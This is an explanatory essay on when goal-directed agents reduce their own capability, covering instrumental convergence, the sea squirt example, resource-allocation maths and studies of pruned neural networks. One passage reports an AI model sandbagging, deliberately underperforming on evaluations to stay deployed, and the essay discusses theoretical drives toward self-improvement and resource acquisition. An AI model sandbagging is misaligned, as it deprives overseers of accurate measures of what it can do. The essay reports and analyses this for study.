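# When self-modification makes a goal-directed agent less capable

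## What it means for an agent to make itself less capable

An agent makes itself less capable when it changes its own code, memory, weights or decision rules in a way that leaves it able to do less. Some programs delete parts of their own code, some training methods leave a network with fewer skills than it had, and some idealized agents do best by giving up an option. These cases seem to conflict with a well-known argument in the theory of artificial intelligence, the argument that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to become more capable because greater ability helps with most of the things it might want. Only some of the cases count against the argument, and identifying which ones requires a few definitions.

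### Agents, objectives and optimizers

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as a system that carries out complex tasks, uses tools and acts on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. Theorists usually mean something broader. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defines an intelligent system as anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever it is built from. This includes chess programs and agents that exist only as mathematical models. The broader definition is more useful here because many of the cases come from theory.

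An objective is the rule that scores how well things have gone, such as by counting games won, tests passed or images labelled correctly. A narrow objective scores only a small part of what the agent can do, or covers only a short time. If a household robot earns points only for chess games it wins this afternoon, its objective is narrow in both ways.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The paper's example of something that isn't an optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for anything. The person who designed it did the searching. Most image-recognition networks are like the cap. A training algorithm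 searched through possible values for the network's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and kept values that gave few errors. The finished network labels pictures without doing any such search itself.

Some networks might predict the results of several plans and pick the best. Such a network is an optimizer, as is the algorithm that trains it, and their objectives need not match. Hubinger and colleagues loosely compare this to evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, but the human brains it produced pursue other aims, and people sometimes decide not to have children.

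Self-modification is an agent's change to its own code, memory, weights or decision rules. The idea goes back at least to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 (*EvoUndo*, 2026). Today the part an agent edits is often its harness, the code around a language model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, manages its history and decides when it stops. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), Xu froze a model's weights and had the agent rewrite the harness it was running on.

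### Capacity and capability

Capacity is what an agent has to work with: parameters, memory, computing time, code or, for an agent that proves theorems, logical axioms. Capability is what the agent can do, measured by the range of tasks it succeeds at and how often it succeeds. An agent can gain capacity and become less capable, or lose capacity and become more capable, though the two are easy to confuse because larger models are so often better.

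In April 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released a language model with 27 billion parameters. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports that the model outperformed the company's previous open flagship, which has 397 billion parameters, on all major coding benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks*, the new model scored 77.2 to the older model's 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, and 59.3 to 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line. The new model's files are also smaller, at 55.6 gigabytes compared with 807, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026).

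Whether the newer model counts as smaller depends on whether one counts all parameters or only those used at each step. The newer model has far fewer parameters in total, but it uses all 27 billion of them at each step, while the older model activates only 17 billion.

Extra capacity can also fail to improve performance. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) compares models of many sizes on one task, predicting the next activity in a recorded process. Size made little difference in most of the model families, but the distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model, performed worse as they got larger. The same can happen with code. One of the four models in Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, ended up with a harness that scored below the 49-line program it had started from.

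Capacity still matters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares trends in reasoning and factual recall. On reasoning benchmarks, the capability that developers get from each parameter has doubled about every three and a half months. If factual recall had kept pace, accuracy at a given model size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the measured rise was indistinguishable from zero. Better training can apparently improve a model's reasoning without adding parameters, but not its factual recall. An agent that cut its own parameters might therefore still reason well but lose factual knowledge. Counting parameters or lines of code can't establish whether the agent has become less capable, so one has to test the abilities it may have lost.

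### Hiding an ability and losing it

Researchers cannot observe a capability directly when they test a system, so they infer it from how the system behaves in particular contexts. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) makes this point and adds that the tools available to the system also affect the result. A low score may mean that the system has lost the ability or that it did not use it.

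*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes several such cases. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found instances of OpenAI's o3 model sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on scientific questions to remain in deployment. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute discovered that they had been underestimating models on a cybersecurity test because the models sometimes refused to continue the task.

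*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's account, on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that sandbags or refuses therefore still has the ability. An agent that has deleted the only code through which it can open an image file has lost the ability to interpret images, at least until it writes the code again, because it would fail if it tried. The underlying network may still be able to interpret pictures, but the agent as a whole, network plus harness, cannot. In practice, an evaluator can change the prompt, the incentive or the tools and see whether the score recovers. If it recovers at once, the system had the ability all along. If it recovers only after retraining, it is less clear whether the system had the ability, and the amount of retraining is probably the best guide.

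### What the cases are meant to test

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and greater intelligence. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He counted self-improvement among them because a system that makes its algorithms more efficient performs better for the whole of its future, whatever its goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual form, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue means that would raise their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He expected many types of agent to pursue cognitive enhancement, but allowed for exceptions, such as when the drawbacks of greater intelligence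 outweigh its benefits. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes the claim on different grounds, arguing that an improved AI would threaten its unimproved original much as a smarter-than-human AI threatens humans.

Bostrom words his thesis with "many" and "likely", so a single agent that makes itself less capable does not refute it. A large class of ordinary goals for which having less ability is regularly the better plan would count against it. Goals designed to make an agent reduce its abilities would not. Bostrom himself remarks that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The relevant cases are those in which the agent has some other goal, such as winning at chess or keeping accounts, and still ends up less capable.

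### Three kinds of loss

A chosen reduction is a loss of capability that the agent foresees and prefers because it serves the agent's goal. For example, a couple who move to the middle of a city might sell their car, knowing they can no longer drive to the coast on a whim, because they would rather have the money.

In a side-effect loss, an agent loses an ability that its objective doesn't measure, so nothing in the process works against the loss. A delivery driver who has followed a navigation app for ten years may find that she can no longer read a map. She never decided to give up the skill. Her employer scored her on parcels delivered, and because she could find each address with the app, losing the skill didn't lower her score.

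A reduction in capability is mistaken when it leaves the agent worse off by its own objective and the agent makes it because it misjudged the change. For example, someone short of disk space might delete a folder that looks like duplicates, then a month later need the tax records that were in it.

One way to tell the three apart is to ask what the agent would do if it knew the full consequences beforehand. The couple would still sell the car, and the owner of the tax records would leave the folder alone. The objective provides no basis for judging the side-effect loss, since the change scores the same with or without it. The classification also depends on the period over which consequences are counted, so a case is hard to classify if its description omits the time horizon. For example, if the app fails on a rural road and the parcels arrive late, the driver's ten years of reliance begin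 to look like a mistake when judged over a whole career.

### Whose choice it was

The instrumental convergence thesis concerns what agents have reason to do in pursuit of their goals, so only a change that the agent itself chose, with some grasp of the consequences, is direct evidence about it. Natural selection, a training algorithm or an engineer can also shrink a system. If an engineer removes half the weights from a network so that it will fit on a phone, that choice is evidence about the engineer's goals, not the network's, and the network may not have any.

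Changes made by an outside optimizer (a person, training algorithm or selection process that alters an agent without the agent choosing the change) still provide some evidence. They can show that an objective needs less capacity than expected, and an agent with the same objective could in principle discover this about itself. But they don't show that the agent would then reduce its capacity, or that it wouldn't use the freed resources for something else.

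Many recent experiments fall in between. In Xu's experiment, the agent edited its own harness and could add or delete whatever it liked. But it did so because a prompt had asked it to improve the harness, and an outer program limited how many lines it could add in each round and discarded versions that failed a check. Deleted lines did not count towards the limit, so if an agent under such a rule trims its code, it does so partly because of the rule. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) warns against calling every such change "self-improvement", since a new tool and a widened permission alter an agent in different ways, which the single label hides.

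### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a thought experiment, a trained network and an agent that edits its own files:

1. Who changed the system, the agent or an outside optimizer?
2. What was being optimized, and over what period?
3. What was lost: capacity, capability, or only the display of an ability that is still there?
4. Could the agent, or anyone else, get it back?
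5. Did total resources fall, or did they move from one use to another?

Experiments often measure improvement more narrowly than their descriptions suggest. An agent told to "improve" may be scored on a few dozen tasks. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), rewriting a whole harness without constraints easily leads to memorizing those tasks and increases the amount of text the model has to process. The agent can also lose an ability that none of the tasks require without lowering its score.

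Recovery is a matter of degree, and how hard it is seems to depend on which abilities the agent still has. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes 12 small models that were trained on text without any documents on a chosen subject (astronomy, the programming language Rust, or Chinese) and then given the missing material. Eleven of them closed half of the accuracy gap with between 1.9% and 7.5% of the subject data that a model starting from nothing needed. In a larger test, the researchers withheld the names of capital cities from models of 7 billion parameters. Late in training, these models could learn the capitals with as little as 1.1% of the text needed from scratch, but from earlier stages of training they did not reach the same level. None of the models had ever known the missing material, so the parallel with forgetting is inexact,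 but the results suggest that an otherwise competent system needs little data to fill a narrow gap, provided that someone has kept that data, and that damage to general competence is much harder to repair.

An agent that edits itself may also damage what it would need to repair itself. *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability* (2026) describes this problem for harnesses that change while they are running, where a faulty modification can disable the process needed to recover from it. An operator with a backup can restore such an agent in minutes, but without the operator the loss may be permanent, so the fourth question has to specify who would do the recovering.

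An agent can shrink one of its parts without becoming less capable overall, just as a firm can close one office to enlarge another without becoming a smaller firm. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects efficient agents to constantly move resources between their parts until an extra unit would bring the same gain anywhere. For example, an agent that shortens the record of its past work to leave room for the present task loses some memory, but may well become more capable as a result. Anyone who looks only at the part that shrank will mistake this for evidence against instrumental convergence, when the thesis predicts it. Judging whether an agent has become less capable therefore requires looking at the whole agent, along with any copies or successors it has built and any money or computing time it holds elsewhere.

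## The sea squirt and the cost of keeping a brain

The usual example of a creature that gives up intelligence is the sea squirt, which Bostrom uses in a footnote to his exceptions to cognitive enhancement. The larva of this marine animal swims until it finds a suitable rock, where it attaches itself for its adult life. It then has less need to process information and digests part of its own brain, the cerebral ganglion. Bostrom adds that academics sometimes see something similar in colleagues who get tenure. Dennett (1991) had already made the same joke about the sea squirt in *Consciousness Explained*.

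The reasoning behind the story is sound. A brain uses a lot of energy, and an animal that no longer needs one would do better without it. But the sea squirt is a poor example, because the adult has a larger brain than the larva.

### What the sea squirt loses and gains

Biologists know the details best from *Ciona*, a common sea squirt. Its larva looks like a tadpole about a millimetre long, and its brain probably has 177 neurons, according to Mars in *The Fox, the Shrew, and You*. In *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis*, Capitanio, Mercurio and colleagues (2026) collected larvae at three stages to see which proteins change. About two hours after hatching, the larvae were swimming vigorously. By ten or eleven hours they had attached to a surface and absorbed at least half of the tail, and between fourteen and eighteen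 hours the body began to turn towards its adult position. The changes in protein levels pointed to several processes, including autophagy, in which cells break down and recycle their own contents, so "digests" is a fair word for what happens, but "eats" is not.

Horie, Shinki and colleagues (2011), in *Ependymal cells of chordate larvae are stem-like cells*, tracked larval cells through metamorphosis with fluorescent proteins that change colour under light. Most of the larva's neurons disappeared and only a few kinds survived, but most parts of the larval nervous system other than the tail nerve cord remained and helped form the adult one. Non-neuronal cells called ependymal cells behaved like stem cells, and some became neurons. Gigante, Piekarz and colleagues (2024), in *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate*, found evidence that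 some adult neurons begin to form in the larva and survive metamorphosis.

Tolstenkov, Norland and Chatzigeorgiou (2026) report in *Embodied postural dynamics underlie behavioral diversity in a benthic sessile chordate* that the resulting brain has about ten times as many neurons as the whole larval nervous system. They suspect that biologists have neglected it because of a misconception that a stationary animal needs no brain. NeuroDojo's *Sea squirt myths busted* (2008) had already countered this by quoting a 2005 review by Mackie and Burighel, which says adults have "perfectly good brains". Bostrom's footnote also names the wrong organ, because the cerebral ganglion is the adult's brain. *Spatial transcriptomics of Ciona adult brains reveals functional zonalization* (Zeng, Gyoja and colleagues, 2026) describes it as developing during metamorphosis from progenitor cells in the larval brain.

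The adult sea squirt's brain has many functions. Osugi, Sasakura and Satake (2017), in *The nervous system of the adult ascidian Ciona intestinalis Type A*, traced 18 main nerves from it to the body wall and the two siphons through which the animal pumps water, and other nerves to the rectum and ovary. The brain controls the rate of pumping, and the animal takes in more water when the water is poor in food, as Mars explains. Tolstenkov and colleagues filmed adults and identified 16 stereotyped patterns of behaviour. An animal contracted at once when poked near the oral siphon, but a current of water tended to produce contractions only after several minutes.

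The sea squirt does lose its ability to swim and the light-sensitive cells it had as a larva. But *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks* notes that adults still respond to changes in light by closing their siphons and releasing eggs and sperm. The animal has replaced a small nervous system suited to swimming with a larger one suited to staying still.

The sea squirt also didn't choose any of this. Natural selection, an outside optimizer, produced the developmental programme that each larva follows. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, says that evolution removes only the failings that actually led animals to have fewer offspring, whereas a self-improving system would consider situations it has never met. His example is a bird that evolution had not prepared for car bumpers. It mistook its reflection in one for a rival and attacked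 it every day for a month.

The tenure story's point about energy use remains. According to Mars, the human brain uses nine times as much energy as the average organ, and any agent that uses resources to run a part of itself has some reason to ask whether that part is worth them.

### When an agent may prefer to know less

In the standard model of decision-making, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by making the best decision with it than by making the best decision without it. Bostrom points out that this value is never negative, and that it is zero if the information will never change a decision. It can't be negative because the agent can always ignore what it has learned. An agent can prefer less knowledge only in situations that the model leaves out, and Bostrom describes several.

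The most ordinary reason for an agent to discard knowledge or intelligence is that keeping it takes storage and processing. Acquiring a skill also takes time and effort, which is a reason not to learn it, but not a reason to get rid of it afterwards, because by then the agent has already made the effort. At that point the effort counts in favour of keeping the skill, since the agent would have to repeat it to get the skill back.

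An agent with access to reliable experts may also have little need for its own knowledge. Bostrom concludes only that such an agent may be indifferent to having that knowledge, so it would prefer to do without it only if maintaining it also took resources. For example, a firm with a good outside accountant might close its bookkeeping department to save on salaries. The firm can still produce its accounts as long as the accountant stays honest and available. Whether it has become less capable depends on whether the accountant's help counts as part of the firm's capabilities.

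Some improvements in rationality aren't worth making. If an agent's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look favourable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom argues that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving the inconsistency alone and may save effort. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove as many such vulnerabilities as they can. Bostrom seems to be right, at least where repairs take a lot of resources. An agent that uses a lot of resources to guard against a bookmaker it will never meet is wasting them, and such waste is one of the vulnerabilities Omohundro describes.

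In Bostrom's remaining exceptions, an agent has reasons unrelated to upkeep for avoiding knowledge. It might value ignorance of certain facts for its own sake, as a reader prefers not to know how a detective novel ends. It might also benefit from how other agents respond to its ignorance, as with some commitments and signals.

These exceptions matter less for some agents than for others. If an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence, Bostrom expects it to value cognitive enhancement very highly, because being first could let it shape the future. But he thinks even a superintelligence without rivals might decline to develop a particular technology, for instance because it foresees no use for the technology or cares little about the distant future, when the benefits would arrive.

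Bostrom applies the point about storage to goals as well. An agent's utility function determines how much it values each outcome. If part of that function takes a lot of storage or processing relative to the chance that it will ever make a difference, the agent has a reason to simplify its goals by discarding it. For example, an agent that manages a shipping fleet might delete its detailed preferences about a route that closed years ago. A preference against poisoning the crew might also rarely affect a decision, but by the agent's present goals it would be worth keeping even if it took a lot of storage, because the stakes are high.

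Deleting a preference is also harder to undo than deleting a skill. An agent that has deleted its map-reading code can realize, when it gets lost, that it needs the code back. An agent that has deleted its preferences about a shipping route may have no reason to restore them if the route reopens, because its remaining goals don't include them. A deletion that seemed sensible could therefore turn out to be a mistake by the standard of the agent's original goals, and the agent would not try to correct it.

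### The resource balance principle

When deciding what to cut, an agent should consider both the resources a part uses and what else it could do with them. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an agent should move resources between its parts until an extra unit would bring the same gain in any of them. He illustrates this with the heart and lungs, which compete for space in the body. If a little more space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, a designer should take it from the lungs.

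To derive it, suppose that an agent has a fixed total R of some resource, such as memory, and gives r₁ units to its first subsystem, r₂ to its second and so on. Its expected utility, U, depends on how it divides the total. The marginal value of subsystem i is the rate at which U rises as that subsystem gets more, or ∂U/∂rᵢ. If the first subsystem has a higher marginal value than the second, and the second has something to give up, the agent can move a small amount ε from the second to the first. Expected utility then changes by about

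ε × (∂U/∂r₁ − ∂U/∂r₂),

which is positive, so the original division wasn't the best one. At the best division, no such improvement is available. Every subsystem that has some of the resource must therefore have the same marginal value, which economists usually call λ.

This argument doesn't apply to a subsystem that has nothing, since the agent can't take anything from it. The full condition is that ∂U/∂rᵢ equals λ wherever rᵢ is above zero, and is no greater than λ wherever rᵢ is zero. If each additional unit given to a subsystem adds less value than the last, a subsystem whose marginal value is below λ even at zero should get nothing.

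Suppose an agent divides 20 units of memory between a planner, a vision system and a store of chess openings. With x units, the planner has a marginal value of 20 − x, the vision system 12 − x and the chess store 3 − x. The best division is 14 units for the planner and 6 for the vision system, which gives both a marginal value of 6. The chess store gets nothing because its marginal value is never more than 3. If the agent had started with 13 units for the planner, 5 for the vision system and 2 for the chess store, it would lose 4 in value by deleting the openings and gain 13 by splitting the freed memory equally between the other two.

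After the deletion, the agent can no longer look up openings, but it still uses all 20 units of memory. Because λ is 6, an extra unit would add about 6 to its expected utility. With 29 units, it would give one back to the chess store. An agent can delete a module because memory is scarce and still have reason to acquire more memory. Omohundro accordingly treats the resource balance principle as part of a drive towards efficiency, alongside a separate drive to acquire resources.

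The total falls only if holding resources has a cost. Memory that costs nothing to hold can't make the agent worse off, because the agent could leave it empty. Even Bostrom's agent that wants only 32 paperclips could use it to recheck its count. If each unit of memory costs 8 to hold, the agent in the example should cut its total from 20 units to 16, with 12 for the planner and 4 for the vision system. If each unit costs 4, it should expand to 24. In general, the agent gives up memory when λ is below the cost of holding a unit and acquires more when λ is above it.

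An agent that reduces its holdings of one resource may end up with more of another. If it gives up a rented server, for example, it can spend the money it saves on something else. Its total resources are more likely to fall if its objective penalizes holding them. Omohundro suggests that designers could try goals with built-in limits on resource use, although he expects such systems to still face pressure to acquire more.

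He also applies the principle to memory in the everyday sense. A memory is useful to a rational agent only if it improves later decisions, so the agent should keep a full record of an experience that taught it how to stay alive, such as an encounter with a tiger. It might compress less important memories, combine others into a general model and forget the least useful. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007, abstract) extends the same drive towards efficiency to an agent's choice of theorems, language and logic.

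### Whether to keep a module

Many parts of an agent are useful only when complete. For example, half of a program for opening image files can't open any, so the agent can't trim the program a little at a time and must compare the resources the whole program uses with its benefit.

Suppose keeping a module lowers an agent's reward by 2 per step, and the module adds 50 whenever the agent needs it. If the chance of needing it is 10% at each step, the module adds 5 per step on average, and the agent should keep it. If the chance is 1%, the module adds only 0.5 per step, so keeping it loses the agent 1.5 per step on average, or 150 over 100 steps. The break-even point is a 4% chance.

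On these numbers, an agent facing a 1% chance should shed the module. But suppose an emergency may also occur at the end of the 100 steps, with probability q, and that dealing with it is worth 1,000 and requires this module. The expected value of keeping the module is then 1,000q − 150, so the agent should keep it if q is above 15% and shed it if q is below. At 10%, shedding is the better choice, so the loss of 1,000 that follows one time in ten doesn't show that the agent made a mistake.

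Whether the agent should keep the module depends on how far off the emergency is and how much the agent values later steps. If the emergency would come after only 10 steps, keeping the module until then would lose 15, and a probability above 1.5% would justify it. If it would come after 700 steps, the agent would lose 1,050 by waiting and should shed the module even if the emergency is certain. If the agent values each step 1% less than the one before, the probability needed to justify keeping the module for an emergency after 100 steps rises from 15% to about 26%. If its objective ends just before the emergency, the agent has no reason to prepare for it, however likely it is.

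Uncertainty matters most when the agent can expect to learn more. Suppose that after 20 steps it will find out for certain whether the emergency is coming. It can keep the module until then at a net loss of 30, and shed it if there will be no emergency. If the emergency is coming, the agent loses another 120 by keeping the module for the remaining 80 steps and gains 1,000 at the end. The expected value of waiting is 880q − 30, which is positive whenever q is above about 3.4%. With q at 10%, an agent that had to decide once and for all should shed the module, but an agent that can wait should keep it for now and can expect to gain 58. Waiting is better because an agent that has permanently deleted the module can't use what it learns.

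The option is worth less if the agent can rebuild the module. If an agent that sheds the module can rebuild it instantly at a loss of 500, it loses only that amount in an emergency instead of 1,000, and the threshold without advance news rises from 15% to 30%. If the loss from rebuilding is 100, the agent should shed the module even when the emergency is certain, because it would lose 150 by keeping the module and only 100 by rebuilding it once. Among animals, an adult sea squirt of the genus *Ciona* can regrow its entire central nervous system. Dahlberg, Auger and colleagues (2009), in *Refining the Ciona intestinalis Model of Central Nervous System Regeneration*, observed more than 100 sea squirts regrowing nervous tissue after surgery and found that reflexes returned one after another.

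A software agent can often use fewer resources by storing a copy of the module instead of running it. Suppose storage reduces the agent's utility by 0.1 per step, loading the copy doesn't reduce it at all, and having the module in an emergency adds 1,000. Storing the copy for 100 steps reduces utility by 10, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an emergency in that time is at least 1%. The agent would then have little reason to delete the module unless an emergency was very unlikely. But it must be able to load the copy in time. A self-driving car can load its parking software when it reaches the car park, but it has to keep its emergency braking software running.

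## Pruning and distillation: what a network loses when it is made smaller

An agent can easily decide whether to keep a module if it knows how many resources the module uses and how often the module will be needed. Nobody knows these numbers for the parts of a trained neural network, so engineers use a sample of data to estimate which parts they can do without. Pruning deletes some of a network's parameters, and distillation trains a new network, usually smaller, to imitate an existing one. The results show what happens to abilities that the sample doesn't exercise. Engineers usually choose these reductions rather than the network itself, but an agent that pruned itself would also have to rely on a sample.

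### Which weights to delete

Most of a network's parameters are weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing between its units. The simplest way to prune is to delete the smallest weights, but the network's error can be very sensitive to a small weight. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla proposed ranking weights by saliency, which is how much deleting a weight changes the error. Deleting each weight in turn and retesting the network would take far too long, so they estimated saliency from how the error curves around the trained weights.

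Let E be the error averaged over the training data, and suppose that each weight uᵢ changes by a small amount δuᵢ. To second order, the error changes by

δE ≈ Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ,

where the last sum runs over pairs of different weights. Here gᵢ is the slope of the error as uᵢ changes, hᵢᵢ is the curvature, or how fast that slope itself changes, and hᵢⱼ measures how two weights interact.

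Two simplifications leave only the middle sum. If training has reached a minimum of the error, every slope is zero. Le Cun and colleagues also ignored the interactions, because even their network of about 2,600 weights had 6.5 million second derivatives. Deleting a weight means setting it to zero, which is a change of −uᵢ, so its saliency is

sᵢ = hᵢᵢ uᵢ² / 2.

Suppose one weight is 0.1 and has a curvature of 40, while another is 0.5 and has a curvature of 1. Their saliencies are 40 × 0.1² / 2 = 0.2 and 1 × 0.5² / 2 = 0.125, so pruning removes the larger weight first.

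Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network that read handwritten digits. The saliencies predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights. When they retrained the network after deleting, they could remove about 60% of the weights, more than half of the network's capacity, with almost no change in its error on either the training or the test digits.

They had previously used the same scores to cut a whole layer from a larger version of the network, which halved its parameters. Its mean squared error on test digits rose by 50%, but it misclassified fewer of them, so whether it became worse depends on the measure.

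Ignoring interactions between weights can lead to bad choices about which to remove. If two equal weights carry the same signal to the same unit, deleting both raises the error by twice the sum of their saliencies, because each saliency measures the effect of deleting one weight while the other remains. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, used all the second derivatives and concluded that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

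### Why unused weights look worthless

A more basic limitation is that the curvature is an average over whatever data the engineers chose. For a weight that carries a signal x from one unit to another, the curvature on a single example is x² times a factor that depends only on the receiving unit. If x is zero on every example in the data, the curvature and the saliency are both zero, however large the weight is. A weight that the network uses only for reading letters would therefore appear useless if the engineers measured its saliency on digits.

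A rarely used weight gets a low score for a similar reason. Suppose a weight of 2 has a curvature of 40 on one example in 1,000 and zero on the rest. Its average curvature is 0.04 and its saliency is 0.04 × 2² / 2 = 0.08, so pruning would remove it before either of the two weights above. On the examples where the network uses it, the same formula gives a rise in error of 80.

Deleting a weight that matters only in a rare case is the best choice if the data match the network's future use, but a mistake if that case later becomes common. The same is true of deleting a module that an agent needs only in emergencies.

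### Rare cases and average accuracy

Average accuracy can hide such losses. Suppose 1% of the photographs in a set show something unusual. If a network's accuracy on those falls from 80% to zero, its average accuracy drops by only 0.8 percentage points.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for losses of this kind in image classifiers. One of their datasets was ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each of four pruning levels, where they gradually removed the smallest weights during training. They then tested whether each class's accuracy, relative to the network's overall accuracy, differed between the pruned and unpruned groups, so a uniform decline across all classes would not have counted.

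With half of the weights removed, average accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 classes shifted by a statistically significant amount. With 90% removed, average accuracy was 72.60% and 637 classes had shifted. At the significance level used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance, so the 68 that passed at 30% pruning mean little, but chance can't explain 637. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated in particular classes.

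Hooker and colleagues also identified the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, these made up about a tenth of the ImageNet test images. They were already hard for the unpruned networks, which classified about 40% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images.

To find out what made these images different, the researchers asked 85 people to describe a sample of affected and unaffected images. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. But 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, also compared with 9%, so part of what looks like forgetting is the network changing its answer on images that were poorly labeled to begin with.

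The loss of fine distinctions does seem real, and pruned networks also did worse on degraded images. At 90% pruning, accuracy was 40% lower than an unpruned network's on images with one type of visual noise, but only 8% lower on images with altered brightness. Hooker and colleagues suggest that a large network uses much of its extra capacity for unusual cases. Their pruned networks may never have had the missing abilities, though, because they pruned them during training.

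### Pruning language models on a narrow sample

Large language models are expensive to retrain, so engineers often prune them after training using a small calibration set, a sample of text that they run through the model to see which parts matter. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights from LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and varied only the calibration set. They used SparseGPT, which, like Optimal Brain Damage, estimates second derivatives from data. Each calibration set contained 128 passages. The table gives the percentage of its original score that the model kept on three kinds of test.

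| Calibration text | General | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 60.7 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Mathematics problems | 46.2 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mostly code | 58.1 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Equal mixture | 59.7 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

A model pruned using web pages as calibration text could barely program, but the usual tests would not have revealed this. Models pruned with four of the calibration sets differed by only 2.85 points in average accuracy on two tests of common sense. The choice of text also mattered less when the researchers removed fewer weights. When they removed 30% of the weights, web pages preserved 93% of the model's overall ability and the mixture preserved 98%. When they removed 60%, web pages preserved 40% and the mixture 59%.

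The effect is easier to trace in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. Engineers can delete whole experts to save memory. Dong, Peng and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts in each layer, in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025). They removed the experts that ranked in the top half for mathematics but not for coding or science. The model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 77.1 to 67.3, while its science score fell by 1.7 points and its coding score rose by 2. When they removed the experts specific to science, the science score fell by 11.8 points and the mathematics score rose.

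They then kept only half of the experts, using 25 examples of the task to choose them. With a different pruned model for each subject, the average score across eight benchmarks was 66.6, compared with 67.2 for the full model. A single model pruned for all the subjects at once averaged 61.5.

Sometimes the narrowing is intentional. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) wanted a coding model small enough to run on developers' own computers. Using a scoring method from *REAP the Experts* (2025) and a calibration set that was 70% code, he removed half of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 2.1% on code and by 131% on general conversation. The score on one coding benchmark was unchanged, and the score on another fell by 4.5 points. Jha, rather than the model, chose this loss of general ability, which he calls "the intended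 trade, not a defect".

An engineer who calibrates on ordinary web text may cause a similar loss unintentionally. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, removed a quarter of the experts from three models this way. The models kept 92% to 97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests. They kept only 5% to 65% of their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where a model must write out its answer, and no more than 17% on programming tests. When the researchers calibrated on GSM8K training problems instead, all three models kept essentially all of their mathematical ability.

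At 50% pruning, switching the calibration text from web text to mathematics changed about a third of the experts that the method deleted. Drawing a new sample of web text changed only 4% to 6% of them. The researchers think this is because mathematics problems activate fewer experts, and the method tends to delete experts that the calibration text does not activate.

*Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) seems to show the opposite. It reports that web text works about as well as mathematics for calibration. Models calibrated on web text and on mathematics scored 38.9 and 40.8 on a mathematics test, and 61.7 and 58.5 on a test of general knowledge. However, both tests are multiple-choice, and Ali and colleagues also found little damage on multiple-choice tests, so the results may well be compatible. A narrow calibration set also does not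 always make a model narrower. One of Ali and colleagues' models, pruned by half, did better on multiple-choice questions after calibration on mathematics than after calibration on web text.

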